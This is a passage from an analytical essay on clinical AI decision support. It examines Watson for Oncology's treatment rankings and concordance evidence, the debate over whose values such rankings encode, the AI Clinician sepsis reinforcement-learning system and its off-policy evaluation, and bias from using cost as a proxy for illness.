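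Checking the AI's advice also takes considerable time. Suppose a doctor sees 25 patients a day, the AI makes one recommendation for each, and a proper check takes three minutes. She would spend 75 minutes a day checking. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, she would encounter one error every two days on average, so catching each error would take at least two and a half hours of work. Few clinics could spare that time, and after dozens of correct recommendations she would probably start checking less carefully, for much the same reason that false alarms cause alert fatigue.

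Doctors don't have to understand an AI system to notice that its advice doesn't fit the patient. They act on blood tests without knowing how the laboratory's machine works, and they repeat a test when the result makes no sense. Their review can also be valuable even when it is imperfect. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists spared many women needless tests by overruling the AI's warnings.

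Hospitals can also save time by reviewing selectively. The Swedish programme kept a second reader only for the riskiest scans, and a traffic-light signal like the one in the Pakistani follow-up could similarly direct doctors to doubtful advice.

This is a convincing defence of having doctors review AI, but it doesn't answer much of the *BMJ* argument. Doctors can trust a blood test largely because other people have already checked the machine, and an AI system needs the same testing before a busy doctor can safely rely on a quick look at its output. Selective review needs this testing even more, because doctors will look least closely at the cases the software marks as safe, including those it marks wrongly.

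## Watson for Oncology and the ranking of treatments by survival

Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals from about 2014, gave doctors a ranked list of treatments for each patient. Researchers can count errors in a diagnostic vignette because each case has a correct answer, but there is often no single correct cancer treatment, since two patients with the same tumour may want different things. Philosophers debating whose values a treatment ranking should reflect used Watson as their main example.

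### How the system produced its lists

The software used details from the patient's record, such as age, cancer stage, test results and other illnesses. At hospitals that had not linked it to their records, staff typed these details in. The breast cancer version used 270 such attributes, according to *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021). The software then marked treatments green (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended). It also gave information on side effects and links to relevant studies.

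Watson for Oncology's recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, republished in Scientific American. IBM's marketing had implied that they came from analysing a vast medical literature. The doctors specified which treatments suited which patients, and the literature search only added supporting studies, which did not always fit the patient. For example, a South Korean surgeon sometimes saw a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, recommended for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, with a supporting study of patients whose cancer had.

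STAT's reporters watched three of the New York doctors train the system on bladder cancer. The doctors had to decide what it should recommend when a cancer persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder, which the surgeon said seldom cured such patients. Another was more chemotherapy with radiation. The radiation specialist pointed out that there was little evidence to justify recommending either option. In later sessions, the doctors would add real cases from their hospital, but only to reinforce their own choices. The system did not learn from these cases which patients had lived longer.

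Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the hospital's influence a "very unapologetic bias". He argued that the experience of doctors who have treated thousands of patients is the next best thing to a randomised trial. This is a reasonable defence of their predictions about what a treatment will do, but a weaker one of their judgement about whether a small chance of a cure is worth losing a bladder, because that depends on the patient.

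### Agreement with doctors as evidence

Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched what doctors chose. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) found 26 studies of the system, with concordance ranging from 23% to 96%. A Danish hospital measured concordance of about 33% and decided not to buy the system. Some disagreements had non-medical causes, such as South Korea's national insurance system not covering the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

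The high concordance figures often depend on generous counting. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) points out that two early studies counted a match if the doctors' choice was either green or amber. A review, *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, gives concordance for lung cancer as 85% when both categories count, but only 35% for green options alone.

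Even perfect agreement with oncologists would not show that the software helps patients. If oncologists chose the best treatment for 80 out of 100 patients, software that always chose the best treatment would have only 80% concordance. Software that copied the oncologists would have 100% concordance without improving anyone's treatment.

Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish two reasons for giving a task to software: it may do the task better than people, or about as well with fewer resources. High concordance supports only the second reason, though that could still matter a great deal to a hospital without specialists. At one hospital in Mongolia that had no oncologists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, and advice from New York may well have been better than what they could have managed alone. But concordance there would show only that the doctors did what the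 software suggested.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because either side could be right. Suwanvecho and colleagues tried to solve this problem at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. Experienced oncologists compared Watson's green option with the treatment the patient had received, without knowing which was which.

| Result of the comparison | Treatment pairs |
|---|---|
| Both treatments identical | 166 |
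| Different but equally acceptable | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, hospital's preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the hospital's unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

The panel judged Watson's option unacceptable in 75 of the 313 pairs (24%) and the hospital's treatment unacceptable in 47 (15%). The comparison favoured the hospital, because the panel worked there and defined "acceptable" as complying with the hospital's practices. It is still more informative than a concordance figure, and it gives no sign that Watson's advice was better overall than the doctors' decisions. Several of the study's authors worked for IBM, which makes a bias against Watson unlikely.

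The panel's reasons show how hard it is to separate medical judgements from value judgements. It rejected one of Watson's chemotherapy options as too toxic for a 75-year-old with lung cancer. In another case, a 70-year-old with advanced lung cancer had received palliative radiation, which aims to relieve symptoms, and the panel called the hospital's choice unacceptable because the patient should have had chemotherapy. The radiation may have been the right choice if the patient had understood the options and refused chemotherapy, but a test of compliance with hospital practice cannot show whether it was.

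One study, *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020), compared the overall survival of 117 patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice with that of 58 whose treatment did not, and found a significant difference. This is weak evidence of benefit because, according to Wu and colleagues, concordance was generally lower for older patients and those with advanced disease, who tend to die sooner whatever the software recommends.

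IBM had not run a clinical trial of Watson before selling it. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, told STAT that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either, because their value was obvious. The comparison is unconvincing because almost everyone who jumps without a parachute dies, whereas cancer patients already had doctors who often chose the same treatments as Watson. Any benefit from Watson was probably too small to see without a trial.

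### Unsafe recommendations and IBM's response

In July 2018, STAT reported on slides that Norden had presented inside IBM in June and July 2017. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) summarises the report. In one example, Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carried a prominent warning against use in patients with serious bleeding.

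The documents attributed the problems to the system's training, in which engineers had compiled hypothetical cases and one or two doctors had chosen the treatments. The slides also quoted a doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, who said the hospital had bought the system for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases.

IBM told STAT that it had improved the system through 11 software releases in the previous year. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) reports that IBM also called the claims inaccurate and out of date. The company said that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the unsafe recommendations came from testing and did not involve real patients. It defended the hypothetical cases by saying that standards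 of care change quickly, so a system trained on old records can learn outdated treatments.

There is no evidence that anyone was harmed, and testing is supposed to reveal dangerous advice. But hospitals were already using the system with patients when Norden presented the slides, so the tests should have come earlier. The hypothetical cases that the hospital defended can keep the advice up to date, but they don't show whether patients who follow it do well.

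In January 2022, IBM announced the sale of Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. An analyst told AIwire (2022) that Watson Health was supposed to be the "crown jewel" of IBM's Watson products. A consultant quoted by TechTarget said early mistakes in cancer care caused setbacks the business never recovered from. Medtech Insight's *IBM Divests Watson Health Assets To Focus On Cloud And AI Businesses* names three of the products in the sale, but not Watson for Oncology.

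### McDougall's argument

Better testing would not have answered the objection that the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2019. She argued that Watson threatened shared decision making even if its medical information was right. Her argument has four premises:

1. Watson ranks treatments according to one value, maximising lifespan.
2. The patient did not choose that value. It is the same for everyone, though some people with a terminal illness want more chemotherapy and others want only relief from symptoms.
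3. The value is hidden. Doctors and patients see a list that looks like the answer to a technical question, and nothing prompts them to ask what the treatment is for.
4. Discussing the patient's values after the software has ranked the options comes too late. Those values should determine the ranking, and not merely the patient's reaction to it.

She concluded that such systems could bring back medical paternalism, with "computer knows best" replacing "doctor knows best".

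McDougall reports that Watson ranked treatments by disease-free survival, which is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. This differs from lifespan, which is a problem for the first premise that she does not address. Suppose that with treatment X, a patient's cancer would return in year four and she would die in year six. With treatment Y, it would return in year three but respond to further treatment, and she would die in year eight. She would have longer disease-free survival with X but live longer with Y. A patient might reasonably prefer either, since an extra year without cancer is worth something in itself. Disease-free survival is also a poor measure for many patients with advanced cancer, whose treatment never removes all of the disease.

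STAT's investigation raises a more basic doubt about whether any survival statistic determined the ranking. If the New York doctors chose the colours, the list reflected their habits and how they weighed survival against side effects. Both accounts may be true, because the screen could show survival rates beside treatments that the doctors had ranked on other grounds.

### Length of life against quality of life

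McDougall's argument matters only if patients would sometimes choose a treatment other than the one ranked first by survival. Suppose a woman would live five years with constant fatigue and nausea after treatment A, or four years in fairly good health after treatment B. A quality weight expresses how good a year in some state of health is, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is no better than death. She gives a year after A a weight of 0.6, so five such years are worth the same to her as three in full health. She gives a year after B a weight of 0.9.

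| | Years of life | Quality weight | Quality-adjusted years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Treatment B | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

A gives her longer survival but fewer quality-adjusted years than B. If *w* is her weight for A, then A is better when 5*w* > 3.6, or *w* > 0.72, so she only needs to know whether her weight is above or below 0.72. Another patient who minds fatigue less and gives A a weight of 0.8 would have 4.0 quality-adjusted years with A and should choose it.

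These weights leave out a lot. If the woman's daughter is due to graduate in four and a half years, the woman may choose A to be there, even if most of the extra time is miserable. The calculation also uses average survival, while some people would accept a worse average for a small chance of living 20 years. It ignores what her treatment would demand of her family. Her weights may also change, because people often adapt to a disability they expected to find unbearable.

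*Speech and Survival* (McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker, 1981) provides some evidence that people would trade survival for other things. It examined the choice between two treatments for advanced cancer of the larynx. Surgery to remove the larynx gave patients about a 60% chance of living three years, but they lost their normal speech. Radiation preserved speech, but the chance was only 30% to 40%. The researchers interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 business managers) and used their answers to work out which treatment suited each of them. About 20% would choose radiation to keep their voices.

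A ranking by survival would put surgery first for all of them, which would be right for about four in five and wrong for the rest. The sample was small, and healthy people may overestimate how bad it is to lose their voice. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that a reasonable person would consider only survival.

The same study also shows a weakness in quality weights. Volunteers would give up some years of life to keep their voices if they expected to live a long time, but almost none would give up any if they expected five years or less. A fixed weight implies that people would give up the same proportion of their remaining life however long it is. Someone with these volunteers' preferences might choose treatment A in the example above, even if she disliked its side effects as much as a weight of 0.6 suggests.

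### Which premises survive

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied to McDougall with three objections. One was that she confused AI with machine learning, which is only one kind of AI. This is a fair point about terminology, but it does little to weaken her argument, because a ranking can impose a value on patients whether a computer derived the ranking from data or doctors typed it in, as they did in New York.

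He also argued that McDougall overlooked how machine learning could personalise medicine by using large amounts of data. More data could improve a prediction of how long a particular woman would live after treatments A and B. But an accurate prediction of five years with A and four with B doesn't settle which she should choose. Data about her preferences could help with that, but the software would then be letting the patient's values affect the ranking, as McDougall wants.

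Di Nucci's third and most serious objection is that McDougall failed to distinguish giving evidence-based advice from making a decision. Watson only advised, so the doctor and patient remained free to choose an amber option or ignore the list. Some doctors thought Watson made patients more independent. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients received a packet with possible treatments and relevant studies. The doctor who ran the programme said patients could use it to disagree with their doctors.

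The distinction is real, but advice can still heavily influence a decision. Physicians in the vignette experiments tended to move towards the AI's answer, and the Mongolian doctors almost always followed Watson. Di Nucci and colleagues later accepted part of McDougall's concern. They wrote that by choosing disease-free survival, IBM turned a contested goal into the default, and that developers may favour such goals because they are easy to measure.

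The objection also assumes that doctors will notice when the list doesn't suit the patient, but they can be poor judges of this. *Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) cites a survey in which doctors thought 71% of women with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, while 7% of patients did. Doctors expected 96% of women considering chemotherapy to give top priority to living as long as possible, and 59% did. These figures compare groups, so they don't show how often doctors misjudge individual patients, but they suggest that doctors may overestimate how much patients care about survival. If so, a list ranked by survival would reinforce the mistake.

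McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, replied that her view was not apocalyptic, because she saw opportunities as well as risks in such systems. Debrabander and Mertes, in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, then tried to make the dispute more precise by separating decisional autonomy, which concerns how a person reaches a decision, from practical autonomy, which concerns the ability to act on it. The way Watson presents its results may affect decisional autonomy. For example, a red label could put a patient off a treatment before she learns why it is red. Practical autonomy may be affected by how Watson produces its knowledge, because if its trainers never considered a gentler treatment, a patient who wants one may not find out that she could have it.

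Debrabander and Mertes also propose measuring the effect by value-congruence, or how well the treatment a patient chooses matches what she says she cares about. The measure comes from research on patient decision aids, which are leaflets or programs that explain the options. Researchers could ask patients about their goals, randomly assign some of their doctors to use the ranked list, and compare how often the treatment fits those goals with and without the list. This would test McDougall's concern much better than measuring concordance with doctors.

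On the evidence so far, McDougall's first premise is the weakest. Watson's list probably did not reflect a single value, and if it did, that value was not clearly lifespan. But her argument requires only that the ranking reflected somebody's values, and the bladder cancer session shows that it did.

The second premise holds, because the New York doctors set the rankings without knowing what the individual patient wanted. The third is mostly right. Although IBM publicised the hospital's role, even users misunderstood it. A medical director at Jupiter told patients that Watson was like a "worldwide consultation". The colours also did not show how the trainers had weighed survival against side effects.

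The fourth premise is plausible but unproven. The ranking may do little harm if a doctor asks what the patient wants before using the list to look up options, but it may do much more if she opens the conversation with the green option. McDougall could reply that the patient's values should come first even if the final choice is the same, but it is hard to see what a patient who understood all the options would have lost.

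The part of the argument that still holds also applies to newer systems, whether developers train them to maximise survival or use language models that favour goals that nobody chose.

### Value-flexible design

McDougall's remedy is value-flexible design, in which each patient's values determine how the software ranks treatments. It builds on value-sensitive design, an older approach in which engineers consider human values throughout the design process. That approach has mostly dealt with values that a whole group shares, such as attentiveness in a robot that cares for patients. Cancer patients have different values, so the software must be able to rank treatments differently for people with the same disease. McDougall cites a city-planning simulation as a precedent. Its designers decided not to favour any side in advance, and let people with conflicting aims judge each plan by the values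 they cared about most.

Value-flexible software could let the woman choosing between A and B enter how she feels about fatigue and nausea, and rank B first if her weight for A was below 0.72. Related tools already exist. Suwanvecho and colleagues describe iCanDecide, which helps women with breast cancer compare treatments and records their preferences for their doctors to use.

A ranking based on a patient's stated weights could also mislead her if she is unsure of them. The weights she gives in the week of her diagnosis may no longer match her priorities six months later, and McDougall leaves open how a system should adapt to such changes. If the software labelled a treatment green without showing that she was unsure, it would again hide a value judgement, even though the judgement was nominally her own.

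A simpler version might avoid much of this problem. The software could show which treatment ranks first for longest survival, fewest side effects and most time out of hospital. If the same treatment ranked first on all three, the doctor would have less need to ask the patient about her priorities. If the order changed, as it does with A and B, the doctor and patient would know they had to discuss what she wanted before choosing.

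## The AI Clinician and a reward for survival

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), describes the AI Clinician, an experimental system for treating sepsis in intensive care. Watson for Oncology's trainers chose its preferred treatments themselves, whereas the AI Clinician's designers specified only the goal, the patient's survival, and let software work out the doses from old records.

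Sepsis can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat this with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment can starve the organs of blood, while too much fluid can build up in the tissues and damage them. Nobody knows the best doses, and practice varies widely. Doctors have to choose the doses again every few hours, and each dose affects what the patient needs next. Reinforcement learning suits this kind of problem because it looks for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward in the long run.

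### How the system chose a dose

The researchers used 17,083 intensive care admissions for sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital and set aside a fifth for validation. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps. An algorithm grouped steps with similar measurements, such as heart rate and laboratory results, into 750 states. Fluids and vasopressors each had five dose levels, including zero, which made 25 possible actions.

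For each state and action, the software counted how often patients moved to each of the other states in the next four hours. A patient's record ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission, and a penalty of −100 if not.

The expected return of an action is the average reward that follows from it, if the system also chooses the best actions afterwards:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [*R*(*s*′) + *γV*(*s*′)]

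Here *s* is the patient's state, *a* is the action, and *s*′ is a state that might come next. *P* is the probability of moving to *s*′, *R*(*s*′) is the reward on arriving there (zero until the record ends), and *V*(*s*′) is the expected return from then on. The sum covers every possible next state. The discount factor *γ* was 0.99, so later rewards counted slightly less. The system recommends the action with the highest expected return:

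*π*(*s*) = arg max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Suppose a low dose gives a patient a 60% chance of reaching a state worth 70 and a 40% chance of reaching one worth 20. Its expected return is 0.99 × (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20) = 49.5. A higher dose gives an 80% chance of the state worth 70 and a 20% chance of one worth −10, so its expected return is 0.99 × (0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 10) ≈ 53.5. The system would recommend the higher dose.

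A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The software started with a random policy, calculated the value of each state under that policy, and then switched each state to its best action. It repeated the last two steps until the policy stopped changing. The final policy called for less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. The researchers tested it on records of 79,073 admissions at other US hospitals, where patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the AI Clinician's policy.

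### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

On those records, the researchers estimated a value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. Ignoring the discount, a value of 84.5 means that about 8% of patients die, whereas 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. The estimate therefore implies that changing the doses of two familiar treatments would roughly halve deaths. The researchers themselves write that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new sepsis treatments had failed, so there is reason to look closely at how they reached the estimate.

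No patient had been treated according to the policy, so the researchers used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy would perform from records produced under another. They gave each past patient a weight *w*, which depends on how well the doctors' choices matched the AI Clinician's:

*w* = product over all steps of (probability that the AI policy takes the action) / (probability that doctors take it)

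The value of the policy is then roughly the weighted average of the patients' rewards. Suppose a patient went through three steps, and doctors choose the doses she received for 50%, 40% and 50% of patients in the same states. About a tenth of such patients would receive all three doses. If the AI Clinician recommended the same three, she gets a weight of about 10, because she represents herself and nine similar patients whom doctors treated differently.

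A patient counts for almost nothing in the calculation if her doctor departed from the AI Clinician's advice even once. The researchers treated the policy as choosing its recommended action 99% of the time and the other 24 actions 1% of the time in total. If that 1% is spread evenly, one disagreement reduces the patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

Few patients receive the treatment a policy recommends at every step. If doctors agree with the policy 70% of the time, only about 1% of patients will receive the recommended treatment for 13 steps in a row. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's developers, examined this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using a similar sepsis policy from the same Boston database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 counted toward the estimate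 of the policy's performance. If five of 25 patients die, the true death rate could plausibly be from 7% to 41%.

The AI Clinician's test set was about 20 times larger, so more patients would have matched. But a larger sample doesn't make the matching patients typical. In the similar policy's test, the matching patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, while the average for all patients was 13 steps. Doctors have fewer chances to disagree with the policy during a short stay, and patients with short stays may differ from others in how ill they are.

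Doctors' unrecorded reasons for treatment cause a separate problem. Suppose two patients have the same readings, but a doctor sees that one has cold, mottled skin and gives him much more fluid. He dies and the other patient lives. If the database doesn't record the state of his skin, the extra fluid appears to have killed him. This is called confounding, and Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that it is harder to correct for in a sequence of decisions than in a single one. Confounding could explain why the AI Clinician recommended less fluid, but it less easily explains why the system recommended more vasopressor, since sicker patients tend to get more of that too.

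As a second piece of evidence, the developers showed that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they graphed their own policy the same way, but they also found it for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will seem to agree most closely with doctors on the patients who survive.

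### Criticisms and replies

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed to an odd result in the original paper, where a policy of giving no fluids and no vasopressors usually scored higher than the doctors' policy. They argued that the scoring largely excludes hard cases when it evaluates such a policy. If doctors treat a very sick patient aggressively and she dies anyway, her death counts against them but hardly counts against a policy that would have done something different.

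In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug policy scored well because it was scored only on patients who had received neither treatment, who were the healthiest. They said the AI Clinician could not have benefited in this way, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave.

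This explains the odd result but also confirms that the method can rank a terrible policy above the doctors'. A policy could score well without avoiding drugs altogether if it agreed with doctors about patients who are recovering and disagreed about those who are dying. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that withholds treatment only from critical patients, and for this reason does not score its own sepsis policy statistically.

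The developers also said they had limited the AI Clinician to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, nearly a third, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. Even if doctors choose the recommended action 5% of the time at each of three steps, only one patient in 8,000 receives all three. Rare actions are also the most likely to look good by luck, a concern that *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) attributes to Jeter and colleagues. The developers excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, but an action can still look excellent because a few patients happened to do well.

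A weaker criticism came from Jeter and colleagues, who trained their own version on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and showed that it recommended neither for one patient during hours of low blood pressure. The developers correctly answered that this was a different model with different patients, and that one chosen case proves little.

The two sides also disagreed about the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives vasopressors. The record may then show normal average blood pressure alongside a vasopressor, so the software could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. The developers acknowledged that four hours was "quite coarse" and said later versions might use shorter steps.

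Jeter and colleagues wanted the system to earn some reward for keeping blood pressure at a safe level. The developers replied that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that improving such measures can worsen long-term survival. This is a good argument against basing the reward on blood pressure alone. A system rewarded that way might give harmful amounts of vasopressor, since the drug reliably raises blood pressure.

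The developers said the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, but its publicity was less cautious. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* described a system that would "recommend the best treatment approach".

Such policies can also depend on arbitrary choices. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point, the later policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that learned sepsis policies can also change significantly with the length of the time step, the input data and the reward. If two equally reasonable versions recommend different doses for the same patient, a doctor has little reason to follow either.

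### A newer system for vasopressin

More recent work has addressed the narrower question of when to start the drug vasopressin. Doctors usually start with another vasopressor, norepinephrine, and may add vasopressin if blood pressure stays low. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to train a system that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. They evaluated the resulting rule on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

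| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). This is better evidence than the AI Clinician had, because the external data came from many hospitals and the researchers adjusted for how ill patients were from hour to hour. Confounding could still explain the whole association. The researchers calculated that an unrecorded factor would be enough if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the chance of dying by about 46%. The source of the infection, which the model did not include, might be such a factor.

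The rule would also nearly triple the use of vasopressin, a large departure from current practice. Gottesman and colleagues had advised that learning from old records is most reliable for refining what doctors already do. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this rule, but they make a large benefit less likely.

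The reward in this study combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so if the reward favoured lower norepinephrine doses, the system may have gained some reward almost automatically by starting vasopressin. The association with mortality also depended partly on how the researchers weighted the components, and was no longer statistically significant when they weighted them equally.

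Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test the rule prospectively, and they write that it would need randomised trials before bedside use. CHEST Physician's headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, claims more than this, although a critical care doctor quoted in the article says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings before expanding nationally.

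A randomised trial should come before that expansion, and it looks feasible because deaths are common in septic shock. Detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 36% would take about 2,300 patients per group, by the formula used earlier for the Kenyan trial.

Doctors have also seen the AI Clinician's suggestions in an experiment. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used them in 24 patient scenarios, so it could not measure patient outcomes. A recent review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, lists two less ambitious uses of AI: forecasting how much fluid a patient will need, and estimating whether fluid will help. Forecasts are easier to check than treatment policies, because researchers can compare a forecast with what happened next.

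### What a reward for survival leaves out

The AI Clinician's developers wrote that they rewarded survival at 90 days because "this is what matters to patients". Survival is closer to what matters than blood pressure is, but the reward is the same whether a patient recovers fully or leaves hospital with severe brain damage.

Suppose treatment X gives patients an 80% chance of survival, but 40% of survivors are severely disabled. Treatment Y gives a 75% chance, and 10% of survivors are severely disabled. Among 100 patients, the expected results are:

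| | Treatment X | Treatment Y |
|---|---|---|
| Survive without severe disability | 48 | 67.5 |
| Survive with severe disability | 32 | 7.5 |
| Die | 20 | 25 |
| Average reward: +100 for survival, −100 for death | 60 | 50 |
| Average reward after subtracting 50 for severe disability | 44 | 46.25 |

With the AI Clinician's reward, X scores 60 and Y scores 50. If the designers subtract 50 points for each severely disabled survivor, X loses 0.32 × 50 = 16 points and Y loses 0.075 × 50 = 3.75. Y then scores higher, 46.25 to 44, even though the medical facts are the same.

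A penalty of 50 puts survival with severe disability at +50, three-quarters of the way from death to full recovery. If *d* is the penalty, the two treatments tie when 60 − 0.32*d* = 50 − 0.075*d*, which happens at about 41. A designer who chose a penalty of 35 would therefore recommend X to everybody, but would switch to Y for everybody at 50.

It is not obvious who should set this number. Gottesman and colleagues say clinicians should help design rewards. Clinicians are well placed to judge whether a short-term measure such as blood pressure predicts recovery, and what life with a particular disability usually involves. But they have no special authority on how much a patient should mind the disability, and the previous section's figures on breast cancer suggest they can misjudge this badly.

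A survey of the public or former patients would make the number more legitimate, but it would produce an average. If half of patients would set the penalty at 20 and half at 80, the average of 50 suits neither group, and X would be the better choice for half of them. The patient's own number is best when doctors can find it out, but that is difficult in septic shock, because patients are often sedated or confused and the first doses can't wait.

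Subtracting points for disability might also lead the system to accept a greater risk of death for patients who are already disabled. It would receive less reward for saving a man who uses a wheelchair than for saving a man who doesn't, even if both return to the lives they had before. Designers could avoid this by penalising only disability that the illness or treatment causes.

The data may not allow any of this yet. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on survivors' cognitive or physical function, so they couldn't have included it in the reward even if they had agreed on a penalty. The AI Clinician's developers excluded patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, because those decisions no longer aimed at survival. The exclusion was sensible because the software might otherwise have learned to stop vasopressors in the sickest patients. But it also removed many of the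 patients for whom survival was no longer the main goal, and the system had no way to recognise similar patients.

Until the data improve, designers could train several policies, each with a different penalty, and the software could show the doctor when the policies recommend different doses, as in the simpler version of value-flexible design.

### Cost as a proxy for illness

Much simpler software can also have the wrong target. US health systems use algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used algorithm of this kind. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and it predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for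 those needs.

Cost is easy to measure and usually rises with illness. But it also depends on whether people can get care, and Black patients had less access to it. The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital:

| Average per patient per year | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |

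Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions, but their care cost only 12% more. An algorithm could therefore predict cost well and still underestimate how ill they were. At the score where patients qualified automatically for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the percentage of extra-help recipients who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The abstract describes these figures as the percentage of Black patients who receive extra help, but that can't be right, because only the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, which is far too few places for 46.5% of all Black patients.

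As a human check, the programme referred patients who scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their primary care doctor, who received information about them and considered whether they would benefit. Doctors could then add sick patients whom the algorithm had ranked too low, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that they corrected only a small part of the error. Black patients made up 18.2% of the programme, close to the 17.7% expected if patients had been selected by score alone.

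One likely reason is that each doctor saw patients individually, while the error only became obvious when researchers compared thousands of them. Doctors also never reviewed anyone below the 55th percentile. Asking them to review more carefully would have helped some patients, but the algorithm would still have predicted cost. Training it to predict illness instead would address the cause of the error.

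## Language models on clinical dilemmas where values conflict

The AI Clinician's designers defined its goal as a number, so critics could debate whether that goal was the right one. A general-purpose language model has no such number for clinical advice. Its priorities come from its training text, the people its developers hired to write and rank example answers, and the instructions it receives when used.

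Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, used a hypothetical case to show how much a model's instructions can matter. A 14-year-old boy is shorter than about 90% of boys his age. His growth hormone test peaked at 8, below the usual US cut-off of 10 but above the 7 used in many other countries. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections, with rare side effects, and he might gain 2 cm or nothing. The researchers asked GPT-4 to consider the case as his doctor, as his insurer and as his parents.

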